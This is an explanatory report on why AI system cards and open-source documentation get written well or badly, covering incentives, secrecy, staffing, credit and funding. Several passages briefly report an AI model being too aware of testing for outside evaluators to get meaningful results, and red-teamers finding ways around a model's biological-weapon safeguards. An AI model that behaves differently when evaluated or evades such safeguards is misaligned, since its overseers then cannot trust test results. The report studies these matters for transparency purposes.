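Some people don't know what the law requires. *TechOps* (2025) reports on user tests of a set of documentation templates for the AI Act. Many testers, especially those without legal training, were unaware of the Act's documentation requirements. In *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), a survey of 15 people, most organisations were still at an early stage of preparing for the Act and relied mainly on manual checklists. Large AI developers have legal departments, so these findings probably apply more to smaller firms.

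Legal risk can also discourage candour, because someone may later use a company's written record of a possible harm against it in court. Winecoff and Bogen suggest that this could be one reason staff avoid recording ethical problems, though the studies did not report it as a finding. California's penalty for false statements about catastrophic risk can also encourage vagueness, since a vague sentence is harder to prove false than a precise one. However, one of Heger's participants hoped that good records would protect engineers from punishment for honest mistakes.

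### Reputation

A flattering card may not fool people for long. In *Pick Your Poison*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes on a podcast interview, Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts cards with credit ratings. If an agency rates a bond too highly, the borrower will probably still repay, and nobody will learn of the mistake. But if a card reports good results for honesty and the model lies to its users, people will complain online within 48 hours. The company will have fooled only the few people who read cards and turned them against it.

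This is convincing for behaviour that users see every day, but much less so for rare dangers and for models that a company uses only internally. If a company wrongly concludes that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, years may pass before anyone finds out, much as with the bond.

Reputation therefore depends on outsiders who can check the claims. Mamirov and colleagues argue that documentation improves when people can credibly evaluate it. But several evaluators have told the podcast's host that their top priority is getting companies to invite them back. Mowshowitz thinks METR is now so prominent that excluding it would hurt a company more than it helped, but smaller evaluators don't have that protection.

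### Secrecy about methods

A detailed account of how a company trained a model is useful to its competitors. Chang and Custis found that this made organisations hesitate to be open, and Mamirov and colleagues add that the problem is greatest for companies that keep their models' weights private.

Secrecy affects safety information too, because making a model behave well is part of training it. Tan (2026), in *Labs' unpublishable alignment science*, suspects that AI companies have alignment research they can never publish because it would reveal their training methods. This is an outsider's guess, but it fits the findings of Samadi (2026), who compared several companies' system cards in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* and concluded that the evidence most important to a release decision may stay inside the company.

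Readers can't tell whether a company left something out to protect a secret or to avoid embarrassment. This is one of the best arguments for letting METR and other outside reviewers see the full text and determine why parts were redacted.

### Release deadlines

The best models make most of their profit soon after release. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that a model has only a few months before competitors catch up and prices fall, and that each week of delay uses up part of that time. If the period lasts four months, a week is about 6% of it. Ball was writing about government limits on who could use new models, but a delay to finish a model card costs a company just as much.

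A company might accept that downside to fix a dangerous model, but probably not to improve a weak paragraph. In *Attaching requirements to model releases has…*, Greenblatt prefers other approaches to system cards partly because of this pressure on quality.

Deadlines at least get documents finished. Some of Chang and Custis's interviewees worked at companies that required documentation before a launch review, listed it among a project's deliverables or assigned it as a task with its own ticket. But such rules can't guarantee quality. One of Heger's participants said people could fill in minimal information and "still be okay".

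### Use inside the company

Documentation also saves a company work. Chang and Custis's interviewees used it to train new colleagues, trace errors, avoid repeating old mistakes and find gaps in their testing. Without it, knowledge disappears when people leave. In one case, a model changed many times within a few months and its owner then left, so nobody could easily update the documentation.

One team in Heger's study had a valuable dataset, but someone had developed a model with it without any record of where the data came from. A team member called the data "useless" for that reason. The team then designed its own short form for recording where its data came from and stored the form beside the code.

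This is a strong incentive because the company itself benefits, even if no customer or regulator asks for documentation. But it favours notes that colleagues can understand over documents for the public. All but two of Heger's participants described datasets that never left the company, and several considered the code the best documentation. The form that the team designed covered where data came from because that was the problem the team had, and one member saw little use in questions about anything else.

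A company needs an accurate internal assessment to decide whether to release a model, but its managers can read that assessment without publishing it. Outsiders benefit only if the people drafting the system card use the internal assessment and keep the uncertainties it records.

### Will system cards get worse?

In 2026, a writer on the forum LessWrong predicted that system cards would get worse by default, for four reasons:

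- Less time: faster AI development will shorten the time for writing and checking cards. Companies may also test earlier snapshots instead of the released model.
- Mediocre AI drafting: nobody will rely on AI that writes cards badly, and relying on AI that writes them well is safe. The danger is a period in between, when AI drafts are barely good enough to use.
- More secrecy: companies will have more valuable research secrets and will guard them more closely, so cards will increasingly depend on evidence that readers can't see.
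- Stronger motives to mislead: as models become more dangerous, a company that wants to call the risk low will have to mislead people more. An honest card might lead a government to slow the company down, or its own staff to object.

The last reason worries the writer most. The writer also names three forces that could improve cards, but expects them to be too weak. AI can repeat experiments and read far more test records than people can. Companies may try harder because the cards matter more. Governments, rivals and the public will have more reason to examine the cards.

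So far, companies seem to be putting more work into cards, at least at Anthropic. According to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), the card for Claude 3.5 had six pages of assessment in June 2024, and the card for Claude Mythos Preview had more than 200 in April 2026. In between, the card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 ran to 120 pages, nearly three times as long as the previous one (Willison, 2025). Length is a poor measure of quality, but the added pages include kinds of test that the earlier cards lacked. AI has also made some of the testing more thorough, such as the review of training transcripts for the Opus 4.8 card.

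Anthropic's 2026 releases show some signs of the predicted time pressure. The company released three major models between May and September, and the Opus 4.8 card relied partly on earlier snapshots and on conclusions about another model. Anthropic disclosed both shortcuts. The effect of AI drafting is harder to judge because outsiders rarely know which passages AI wrote.

The evidence for growing secrecy is stronger and includes Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's October 2026 study. But METR saw the redacted evidence, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have since given evaluators more access, so a few selected outsiders may be learning more while the public learns less.

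The prediction that companies would become more misleading is the hardest to test, because readers don't notice a successful deception. Anthropic raised one of its risk estimates in its August 2026 risk report, which counts slightly against the prediction. But the report's public wording on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was less informative than the private version, which counts in favor. Neither case involved a finding that might have stopped a release, when the motive to mislead would be strongest.

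Cards have therefore not become clearly worse since 2025, and in some ways they have improved. This doesn't refute the prediction, which is mainly about a time when models are more dangerous and the race between companies is closer to its end.

### The penalty for admitting a fault

A company that reports a fault may attract more criticism than one that reports nothing. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical reading of an Anthropic system card, objects that a judgement about the model's autonomy rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 people. It also objects that Apollo Research got no meaningful results because the model was too aware of being tested, and that the card treated this as minor.

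Both criticisms are reasonable, but the critic could make them only because Anthropic had disclosed the facts. A company that had surveyed nobody and invited no outside testers would have given the critic less to criticize.

Suppose a company discovers a serious fault shortly before a release. If it reports the fault, it gains 2 points in customers' trust but loses 5 through bad publicity, for a total of −3. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that outsiders will find the fault, which would cost it 10 points. The average result of silence is 0.2 × −10 = −2, so silence is slightly better for the company. These figures are invented, but they show how outside pressure can change the choice:

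| Illustrative situation | Report the fault | Stay silent | Better for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside pressure | −3 | −2 | Silence |
| A legal duty to report, with an average penalty of 2 points for silence | −3 | −4 | Reporting |
| Public criticism of silent companies, costing them 2 points | −3 | −4 | Reporting |
| A 40% chance that outsiders find the fault | −3 | −4 | Reporting |

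If a company has no legal duty to report a fault and would not be criticized for silence, reporting is the better choice when the chance of discovery exceeds 30%. The chance is well above that in Mowshowitz's example of a lying model, because users would notice within days. A fault that only the company's own staff could find might have almost no chance of discovery. The company would then lose nothing by staying silent without a legal duty, and 2 points with one, which is still better than losing 3 by reporting. For such faults, the law needs a larger penalty or some way to uncover them, such as inspections or protection for employees who report them.

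A legal duty to report faults may also reduce the harm a company suffers by admitting them. If every company has to report, one company's admission stands out less, and the bad publicity might take away 3 points instead of 5, giving reporting a score of −1.

If a company must disclose only the faults it knows about, it can avoid finding faults by testing less. The EU partly closes this loophole by requiring developers to evaluate models with systemic risk.

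Critics can change the incentives without a new law. The LessWrong writer thinks a poor card should never attract more hostility than a missing one, and suggests that anyone who criticises a disclosed fault should also ask rival companies whether they have the same problem. Rodriguez and colleagues came close to this when they discussed the weaknesses of OpenAI's classifier but pointed out that the makers of competing classifiers had published no comparable figures.

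## Who does the work and how they are paid and credited

A company that wants a good system card may still get a poor one if the people who write it gain little from doing it well. Job advertisements show what two companies pay for editing and coordination, and system cards show which contributors a company names. Companies don't publish how managers weigh this work when deciding bonuses and promotions.

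### The people behind a card

Most of the evidence in a card comes from researchers who contribute alongside their main job. They build a test, run it on the new model and write up the result. At Anthropic, dozens of them contribute to each card, and a specialist then edits it.

Lawyers and communications staff also contribute to model documentation. OpenAI's card for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, credits 55 employees with contributing to the card. At least two of them also appear in the company's list of lawyers for the project, and at least two in its list of communications and marketing staff.

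A third group works outside the company, often for a short time. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI contracted 19 people with doctorates in biology to look for ways around the model's restrictions on biological weapons. Half had tested earlier OpenAI models in this way, and OpenAI chose the others for their background in computational biology. Together they worked about 380 hours over ten days, or 20 hours each, and shared their discoveries in a Slack channel.

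The biologists reported 46 possible ways around the restrictions, and OpenAI judged that three of the reports contained information of practical use for making a weapon. The testing took roughly 127 hours of expert work for each of those three. OpenAI says another safeguard would have blocked all three. It describes the exercise in two paragraphs of the card, without naming the testers or stating their pay.

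Other testers come through outside organisations. People on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts on GPT-5, and 277 led to high-quality reports. For OpenAI's *Sora System Card*, which covers a video generator, testers in nine countries tried more than 15,000 generations between September and December 2024.

Anthropic also uses crowd workers, found through companies that supply people for data work, to compare answers, evaluate safety and try to make models misbehave. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic promises to work only with suppliers that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation" and follow its standards for workers' wellbeing. It doesn't give a pay rate or the number of workers, so readers can't tell what the promise means in practice.

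### What the two advertised jobs pay

The 2026 advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI give salaries for people whose main work is the documents:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Post | Research Operations, External Artifacts | Safety Transparency Editor |
| Salary | $260,000 to $310,000 | $220,000 to $245,000, plus equity |
| Place in the company | Research Operations | Trustworthy AI team in Safety Systems, but listed under Marketing |
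| Location | United States, partly remote | San Francisco |

The bottom of Anthropic's salary range is $15,000 above the top of OpenAI's, and the midpoints are $52,500 apart. It's unclear which job pays more overall, because neither company says how much equity it offers. OpenAI adds equity and, for eligible employees, performance-related bonuses. Anthropic doesn't list equity beside the salary, but it offers to match employees' donations of equity, so at least some employees hold it. Anthropic's specialist also has to run the schedule, which may account for part of the salary difference.

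Both salaries are high enough to suggest the companies consider this skilled work. Anthropic asks for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, and prefers candidates who have worked in science communication, research publishing or technical journalism. It also values experience with regulatory submissions or clinical reports, where a careless sentence can have legal or medical consequences.

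To judge the specialist's status inside the company, it is more useful to compare their pay with researchers' pay than with editors' pay elsewhere. The specialist has to get text from researchers without authority over them, which is harder if everyone knows that the company values the researchers' time far more. A fair comparison would match people of similar seniority and include equity, which can differ greatly between jobs with similar salaries.

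OpenAI may use the Marketing category only for convenience on its careers page. The category would matter more if marketing managers also set the editor's bonus.

### Whose names appear

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 credited staff in unusual detail. It listed them by task and gave many of them titles, some as specific as "throughput lead". It named two "system card co-leads" and separately listed 42 people who had worked on the card and the analysis of the model's broader effects. It credited others for particular tests, such as those on privacy or economic impact.

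Later that year, OpenAI published *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023), a separate credits page for the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The page lists people with their roles and names the employee who compiled the list.

In the 2024 GPT-4o card, OpenAI listed the 55 staff who contributed to the card without saying what each had done. It also named more than 90 outside testers, three testing organisations and the ten people behind one set of evaluations. It added that taking part did not mean endorsing OpenAI's plans for releasing the model.

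Lists like these are less common in recent system cards. The GPT-5 card has no author list at the front and no acknowledgements at the end, although OpenAI names outside organisations such as FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute where it describes their tests. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), published less than two months later, does have an acknowledgements section.

Google names individual contributors in some documents but not in others. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro card has no individual names on its cover or in its opening. The open-weight Gemma 4 models have both a card and a technical report. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026) lists contributors alphabetically, and the first hundred or so names reach only the surnames beginning with J. The list includes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, but doesn't show what each person did.

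| Developer | Document | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 report, 2023 | Staff by task, with 42 people listed for the card and related analysis |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o card, 2024 | 55 staff listed for the card, more than 90 outside testers |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 card, 2025 | No staff list at the front or end; outside organisations in the text |
| OpenAI | Sora 2 card, 2025 | Company as author, with an acknowledgements section |
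| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra card, 2026 | No individual names at the front; unsigned changelog |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, 2026 | No acknowledgements section; unsigned changelog |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, 2026 | No authors or acknowledgements section; general thanks to outside testers |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro card, 2026 | No individual names on the cover or in the opening |
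| Aagnes and colleagues | Gemma 4 report, 2026 | Long alphabetical list of contributors |

In this small sample, names are more common in documents that resemble research papers. Researchers expect to see their names on a paper, whereas readers tend to treat a system card as a statement by the company.

A company has good reasons to publish a card under its own name. It decides whether to release the model, and it should answer for the whole document. An employee named beside a finding about biological weapons or child safety might receive abuse or be recruited by a competitor. A long list of names can also suggest that everyone on it agrees with the conclusions, which is presumably why OpenAI added its disclaimer about the GPT-4o testers.

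When a model card is unsigned, researchers who disagree with it can't signal that by withholding their names. A scientist who thinks a paper overstates its results can refuse to be an author, and colleagues may notice the missing name. With an unsigned card, outsiders also can't tell whether the person who designed a test approved the company's description of it.

### Making a card easier to cite

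The GPT-5 card also appeared on arXiv, a public archive of research papers, in January 2026, about five months after OpenAI first published it. The archive gives each paper a permanent identifier and keeps earlier versions, so researchers can cite the exact text they used even if OpenAI later edits or moves its own web page.

In 2023, OpenAI asked people to cite its GPT-4 report as "OpenAI (2023)" and then gave the same instruction for GPT-4V. Anyone who sees that label without a title has to guess which document it means, a small problem that a clear citation would solve.

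An archived copy needs its own upkeep. If OpenAI corrects the web page but not the archived card, people will keep citing the error. The archive also does little for employees unless the entry names them, since a citation to "OpenAI" doesn't help an editor who is applying for another job.

Researchers can also gain recognition by turning a test into a paper that others can cite. OpenAI's GPT-5 card cites separate papers about some of its tests, including HealthBench and an earlier study of biological threats, and names their authors. Several of those authors were also listed as contributors on the GPT-4o card. Someone who spends a month removing contradictions from a 200-page card gets no comparable publication.

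### The prestige of data and documentation work

The best-known study of this imbalance is "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work" (Sambasivan et al., 2021). It describes "data cascades", problems that accumulate because researchers and practitioners undervalue the quality of their data. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) similarly reports that partners in a project to detect hate speech appreciated what AI could do but often gave much less thought to the difficult and "invisible" data work behind it.

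*A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP* (2023) suggests that researchers who build models often choose projects for which the data already exists, because data work is hard and brings relatively little prestige. Improving a score on a widely reported test can win them publicity and advance their careers. Documentation has the same disadvantage as data work, because no leaderboard ranks people by how clearly they explain a model's limits.

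Two other studies concern people in India who label data for AI systems. For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 annotators, 10 industry experts and 12 AI practitioners, and found that the interests and priorities of people higher up determined how the annotators worked. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) points out that annotators also check models' output and step in when a system fails, yet the field gives high status to algorithms.

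This evidence is narrower than it looks. Sambasivan worked on both the 2021 and the 2022 study, and the hate speech paper and *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP* draw on the 2021 study. None of the five works is about system cards, and all are at least three years old. Newer studies of prestige seem scarce.

An annotator in India, working for a contractor with limited control over the job, is also in a very different position from a specialist in the United States on $260,000 a year, so the annotator's low status is weak evidence of the specialist's. The argument about rewards applies better to documentation, since it covers any work that doesn't improve a score. It also fits Chang and Custis's interviews, which found that companies gave documentation low priority.

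If the argument is right, some tasks on a single card probably carry more status than others. Designing a difficult new test produces numbers that other people will quote, while checking the summary against the rest of the card does not, even though an error in the summary may mislead more readers than an error in the test.

Some evidence points the other way. In a job advertisement, Anthropic calls system cards "some of the most consequential and widely read documents we produce", and both companies are willing to pay well for someone to work on them. But job advertisements are supposed to make the job sound important, so the way a company treats its current staff would be better evidence.

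### Why corrections earn less credit

An employee who wants to impress managers has more reason to start a new system card than to check the last one for errors. A new card appears on the day of a launch, when journalists and customers are paying attention, while a correction usually appears weeks later as one line in a changelog. Managers also learn from a correction that somebody made a mistake, possibly the person fixing it.

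Both advertisements emphasize launches, and neither lists correcting published cards as a duty. Both companies have corrected cards in 2026, but this work may fall to whoever has time.

Anthropic and OpenAI don't sign their changelog entries, so outsiders can't see who found an error or who fixed it. In the first entry in the changelog for the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, a correction made two days after publication, Anthropic credited the Center for AI Safety with contributing to one of the tests of biological knowledge, but didn't name the employee who made the change. An outside organisation can ask to be named, and the credit can help its reputation.

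Companies also have a growing number of old documents to maintain. Google DeepMind's index page lists 53 cards, 27 of them dated 2026, an average of about one every 12 days. Seven cards for older Gemma models are all dated 25 February 2025, which suggests that staff updated them in one batch or moved them to a new site together. None has a later date, which may be reasonable if nothing about the models has changed. But people can keep using open-weight models for years, and someone still has to handle reports of errors in the old cards.

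Staff also move between projects. Only six of the 42 people listed for the GPT-4 card and related analysis appear on the GPT-4o list the following year. Some of the other 36 may have left OpenAI, and others may have been working on something else. A company therefore can't assume that the people who wrote a passage will be available when someone questions it.

### Ways to give more credit

The GPT-4 report is a good starting point for a list of contributor roles because it shows who led the system card and who ran which tests. OpenAI also gave credit for "training run babysitting", which means monitoring a model's training and dealing with problems. A list of roles could just as reasonably include the people who maintain the card.

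Many scientific journals use a standard list of 14 contributor roles called CRediT, which separates writing a first draft from reviewing and editing it. A developer could adopt these roles and add one for corrections after publication. It could then put an employee's name or initials beside each changelog entry, if the employee agreed.

Stating each contributor's role matters more than naming many contributors. An alphabetical list of several hundred people is courteous, but it gives the same credit to someone who spent three months on the safety tests as to someone who answered one question. Managers are also tempted to add their own names to long lists.

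Outside testers should be able to choose how they are credited in model documentation. Some would like to mention the work to future employers, while others may not want strangers to know that they can get instructions for making a weapon out of a chatbot. OpenAI allowed for this in the GPT-4o card, which lists one tester with only an initial for a surname. If testers prefer to stay anonymous, the company can still report their number, qualifications and pay.

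In the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic refers people who want to contact the company to its general support page, where a question about a footnote could easily get lost among billing complaints. A better arrangement would be a dedicated address for corrections and one person inside the company who owns each card, with a formal handover when that person leaves the role. Publicly naming one employee as the contact for errors would work less well because the people on these lists change quickly.

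Credit in the document will still have little effect if managers ignore it. OpenAI says its editor may receive a performance-related bonus but doesn't explain what counts as good performance. Anthropic matches the required years of experience to internal job levels, which its advertisement doesn't describe. Nothing public seems to show whether either company has promoted anyone for work on a card, or whether a researcher who hands in a careless section faces any consequences.

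A company that wanted to count documentation work in promotions would have to choose its measures carefully. Rewarding the number of corrections would favour people who change spellings, or who leave mistakes in the first version to fix later. Better measures would be how quickly someone dealt with errors readers reported, and whether colleagues could rely on the sections that person checked. A manager could also ask each researcher to list, alongside their papers, the model card sections they had written or corrected. This would take very little time and would at least bring the work up in discussions of pay.

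## How volunteer software projects write and maintain documentation

In a volunteer software project, nobody can order a colleague to write a manual or promote them for doing it well. Most such projects are open source, meaning anyone may use and change the code. Many keep their code and documentation on the website GitHub. Anyone can propose a change, but a few maintainers decide which ones to accept.

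Some contributors to volunteer software projects are paid for their work. The Open Source Survey (GitHub, 2017) found that 65% of employed people who contributed to open source did so as part of their job. But their employers set their duties, and the project usually can't assign them work.

### Why people write documentation, and why many don't

*The Types, Roles, and Practices of Documentation in Data Analytics Open Source* (Geiger, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2018) draws on interviews with 11 people who contribute to software libraries for data analysis, which are collections of code that other programmers can reuse. Nine of the 11 had organised or joined a "Docathon", a week-long event for improving documentation.

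Only two of the contributors enjoyed writing documentation as much as writing code. Both had experience with other kinds of writing and were very good at English. Others compared the work to eating their vegetables. One difficulty is that the people who know a feature well enough to explain it have the least need for an explanation.

Some volunteer developers also wrote documentation because they felt responsible for the people who used their software, and others because they had forgotten how their own old code worked. One developer kept getting emails asking how to use a program. After about the fifth, the developer put the answer on a web page, then gradually added examples and a description of each function. Some projects refuse to add a new feature until its author has documented it.

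Good documentation takes skills that programmers may not have. The writer has to know the software well, remember what a beginner doesn't know, and usually write in English. In GitHub's survey, nearly a quarter of respondents said they read and wrote English less than "very well". An editor can help, but few projects have one. Kaplan-Moss, who worked for years on the manual for the web software Django, says in the article series *Writing Great Documentation* that most technical documentation never gets far beyond a rough draft.

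Many of Geiger's interviewees who regularly wrote documentation felt less appreciated for it than for code. One worried that projects would push women into this less valued work. Another received more thanks for documentation than for code, because colleagues disliked writing it. Attitudes seem to differ between projects, and 11 interviews can't show which attitude is more common. All 11 interviewees had worked on documentation, so the study leaves out people who avoid it.

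GitHub's survey of 5,500 randomly sampled respondents from more than 3,800 projects gives a better idea of how common the problem is. Of these respondents, 93% had come across incomplete or outdated documentation, yet 60% of contributors said they rarely or never worked on documentation. The first figure doesn't mean that 93% of projects have bad documentation, since thousands of people can come across the same bad manual. Both figures are nine years old.

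### From a reported error to an accepted change

Someone who finds an error in documentation hosted on GitHub can report it publicly by opening an issue or propose an edit by submitting a pull request. If a maintainer approves the edit, the project merges it into the official version. Opening an issue is less work for the person reporting the error, but somebody else then has to fix it.

*Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (Tan, Wagner and Treude, 2022) describes an example of outdated documentation in glog, a Google library that programs use to record what they are doing. In June 2018, a developer renamed a setting called DGFLAGS_NAMESPACE, but nobody updated the installation instructions, which also mentioned another term that was no longer in the code. The researchers opened an issue about both, and the maintainer deleted the whole page of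 instructions. This was probably reasonable, since they were for a 2014 version of the Ubuntu operating system.

Submitting a correction yourself can take much longer. Geiger and colleagues report that when documentation is stored inside the code, a contributor usually downloads the project, installs it, edits the text, runs tests to check that nothing has broken, and submits the change. They then wait for a review, answer questions, and often revise the text. Some interviewees waited days for approval of changes they had expected to be uncontroversial.

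Projects often recommend documentation to newcomers as a first task, because a bad sentence won't crash the program. Newcomers also notice what is confusing. But they may not know how the parts of the software fit together, and one experienced developer called documentation "both the right place and the wrong place to start". Tutorials can be harder to contribute to than short descriptions of functions, because people argue about tone and style. Developers blocked one newcomer's text because they thought it was "more like an opinion".

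Slow reviews can drive newcomers away. *Improving Fedora's documentation* (Brockmeier, 2025) reports on a talk by two members of the documentation team for Fedora, a version of Linux. One of them, Petr Bokoč, admitted that he had often been slow to review proposed changes. People who had made an effort to contribute saw no response and left. The team also had too few people to find and remove outdated pages.

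Fedora tried to make documentation easier to write by replacing a complicated format, DocBook XML, with a simpler one. Interest rose for a while, then fell. By June 2025, the team described the documentation as "near dormant except for a few long-time contributors". Better tools clearly weren't enough to keep people at Fedora, though one project is limited evidence.

### Finding outdated names automatically

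When a programmer breaks some code, a test may fail or the program may crash. When a change makes the manual wrong, nothing happens. Tan and colleagues built a program that looks for one common sign of this, a name that remains in the documentation after it has disappeared from the code. It works in five steps:

1. Collect the project's README file, which introduces the software, and any pages on its wiki.
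2. Search them for text that looks like the name of a function, setting or other part of the code.
3. Count how often each name appeared in the code when someone last edited the page.
4. Count how often it appears in the code now.
5. Flag the name if the count has fallen from one or more to zero.

In the glog example, DGFLAGS_NAMESPACE went from one appearance to none, and the other term, fPIC, from 21 to none. The program requires an exact match, including capitalisation. It also recognises file names, which would otherwise cause false alarms because they often don't appear in the code.

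Tan and colleagues ran it on the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub and on 2,279 projects published by Google. Some had no names to compare or took too long to analyse, so the totals are smaller:

| | Popular projects | Google's projects |
|---|---|---|
| At least one outdated name in 2022 | 28.9% (265 of 918) | 5.4% (101 of 1,879) |
| At least one at some point in the project's history | 82.3% (658 of 800) | 29.7% (567 of 1,907) |
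| Average age of the names still outdated in 2022 | 4.7 years | 4.2 years |

The 4.7-year average covers only errors that nobody had fixed. It leaves out the short-lived ones, so it doesn't mean that a typical error lasts that long. Among fixed errors in popular projects, about 45% disappeared within a month, though some of those "fixes" were cases where developers had deleted a large amount of code and then put it back.

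Tan and colleagues suggest that Google's projects did better because they were smaller. Employees may also find it easier to keep documentation current than volunteers do, but the study didn't test this.

Some of the flagged names were harmless. The researchers reported problems to 15 active Google projects, in each of which they had checked at least one error by hand. Four projects accepted the report, four said it was a false alarm, and seven had not replied when the paper came out. In one false alarm, a setting was no longer in the code, but some users still needed it to install the program correctly. A careful outsider can mistake a useful instruction for an outdated one.

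The program also misses many errors. If a function keeps its name but changes what it does, its description may be completely wrong without affecting the count. The percentages in the table therefore roughly measure only one kind of outdated documentation, and the true share of projects with some outdated text could be much higher.

A later paper, *Wait, wasn't that code here before?* (Tan, Wagner and Treude, 2023), turns the method into a tool that checks the documentation whenever someone submits a pull request. This is a better time to check because the person who removed a name from the code is still working on the change and knows what replaced it.

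### Contributions written by AI

In a repeat of the survey (GitHub, 2024), 72% of respondents said they used AI tools for coding or documentation. The question combined the two, so the share who used AI for documentation could be much lower.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in 157 open source projects. Documentation was one of the most common uses, along with writing tests and reorganising code. But documentation, bug fixes and following a project's own standards were among the areas where people most often needed to revise the AI's work. Newer models' work probably needs less correction.

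AI could worsen the shortage of reviewers. A contributor can now produce ten pages in the time it once took to write one, but a maintainer still has to check them for accuracy. If Fedora's team couldn't keep up with proposals written by people, it would struggle with many more written by AI. But maintainers could use the same tools to find outdated pages that nobody has time to read.

There is little evidence yet on which effect is stronger. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares pull requests by five AI agents with those by people, including how often each group introduces bugs. Bug rates are useful for judging code, but a misleading sentence in a manual may never cause a bug. Agents also read documentation, and *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) studies how they find and use it. An agent that relies on an outdated page could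 repeat the page's mistake in a lot of new code.

### How projects give credit

A project's history of commits, or saved edits, is the simplest record of who did what. It names anyone who edits a file in the main repository, including the README, but may omit people who report errors, review others' text or answer users' questions. GitHub's standard list of contributors shows at most 100 people, ranked by number of commits.

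All Contributors is a system for recognising work such as documentation, translation and reviewing. A project that adopts it publishes a table of contributors, usually in the README, with a symbol for each kind of work a person has done. All Contributors advises projects not to leave anyone out for contributing little, so someone who fixed one typo can get the same symbol as someone who wrote the manual. Projects may add their own marks to show effort.

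*Which contributions count?* (Young, Trujillo and colleagues, 2021) studied 2,855 projects that used the system. In 29.5% of them, the table named more people than GitHub's list did. On average, though, it named fewer, because somebody has to add each person by hand. The table made some kinds of work more visible, such as suggesting ideas and finding bugs. A project that wants to credit everyone probably needs both lists.

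A name in a table is a small reward, but it can help in a job application. In GitHub's 2017 survey, half of contributors said their open source work had been somewhat or very important in getting their current job. Fedora also created badges for documentation in 2015, but according to Bokoč, they "broke almost immediately and nobody fixed them".

Some projects instead have a dedicated documentation team. Fedora's team runs the publishing tools and coordinates the content, while the groups that produce each edition of the software write much of the text. These groups know the subject well, but a page can go out of date with no one on the documentation team responsible for rewriting it.

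### Google's Season of Docs

From 2019 to 2024, Google's Season of Docs programme funded technical writers to work on documentation for open source projects. In the first two years, Google matched writers with projects and paid the writers a stipend. From 2021, it gave projects grants of $5,000 to $15,000 to hire their own writers.

In the 2021 round of Season of Docs, Google accepted 30 of 82 applicants, and the median grant request was $10,000. Half of the projects produced tutorials or how-to guides. The organisers found recruiting, hiring and paying writers hardest, because most projects had little or no experience of finding and hiring them.

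According to Google, 31 projects hired 58 writers in 2022, with an average budget of $11,679 per project, or an average of about $6,200 per writer if the projects spent everything on their writers. Participants warned that reviewing documentation takes at least as long as reviewing code, so a grant for a writer also creates unpaid work for maintainers.

The best evidence of what happened after funding ended comes from the follow-up to the 2021 round. In November 2022, about a year after the work ended, 25 of the 30 projects reported on their goals. Eighteen had met their original targets, five had met revised ones, and two said it was too early to tell. Of the 24 projects that answered a question about their writers, 18 were still working with their writers, though sometimes only to ask them questions. Four projects had their writer in a paid role.

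These results are encouraging, but the projects chose their own targets and reported their own results to Google, which had funded them. Many measured success by page visits or by a drop in user questions. Google asked whether the projects still worked with their writers, whether they paid them, and whether they felt the work had succeeded. It didn't ask whether the new pages still matched the software, so its findings don't show how many had gone out of date.

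In a few cases, the grant clearly had a lasting effect. The environmental software project Moja Global set up a documentation working group during the 2021 round. The project took part again in 2022 and said its two writers had gone on to lead community meetings and help design the software.

The programme had shrunk to 11 organisations by 2024, according to Google (2024), which told readers that December to watch for news of a 2025 round. Instead, Google (2025) announced on 1 May that the programme was over, leaving 84 case studies online. Google's *Introducing New Open Source Documentation Resources* (2025) presents a guide for maintainers and descriptions of 13 common types of documentation project, both based on the participants' reports. These resources may help a project plan its documentation work, but they don't provide funding for it.

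### Open Web Docs

Open Web Docs, a nonprofit founded in January 2021, pays people to maintain documentation year after year. It works mainly on MDN Web Docs, a free reference for web developers. It began with more than $500,000 from Google, Microsoft, the payments company Coil and others, according to ITPro's *Tech giants rally to keep Mozilla's dev bible alive*. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs MDN and employs its own writers. Mozilla (2022) says the two organisations have separate budgets and share the cost of the work.

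Open Web Docs counts 723 people who contributed to MDN's main text in its report for 2025. Of these, 558 made one change, 132 made between two and nine, and 33 made ten or more. The project accepted 3,158 changes that year. These figures imply that the 33 most active people, fewer than 5% of the total, made at least 44% of the changes. One of them, Joshua Chen, made 400, more than the 316 made by the whole Open Web Docs staff.

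The paid staff also spend much of their time reviewing other people's work. They did about 14% of the reviews of MDN's main text and 27% of the reviews of its data on which browsers support which features. Contributors who make a single change need these reviews most, because they rarely know the site's rules. Paying for a reviewer may therefore help volunteers more than spending the same amount on another writer, although nobody seems to have compared the two.

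Open Web Docs gets most of its funding from a few large organisations, which makes that funding fragile. In 2023, it employed four full-time writers and one part-time writer. A year later, it had two full-time writers, a contractor for the browser data and a director. In 2025, it raised about $662,000, spent $664,000 on staff, and let a part-time team member go. For 2026, it expected to raise about $460,000, including small donations, and spend about $600,000, leaving a gap of about $140,000. Google was one of its two biggest members in 2025 but is not among the supporters named in the forecast for 2026.

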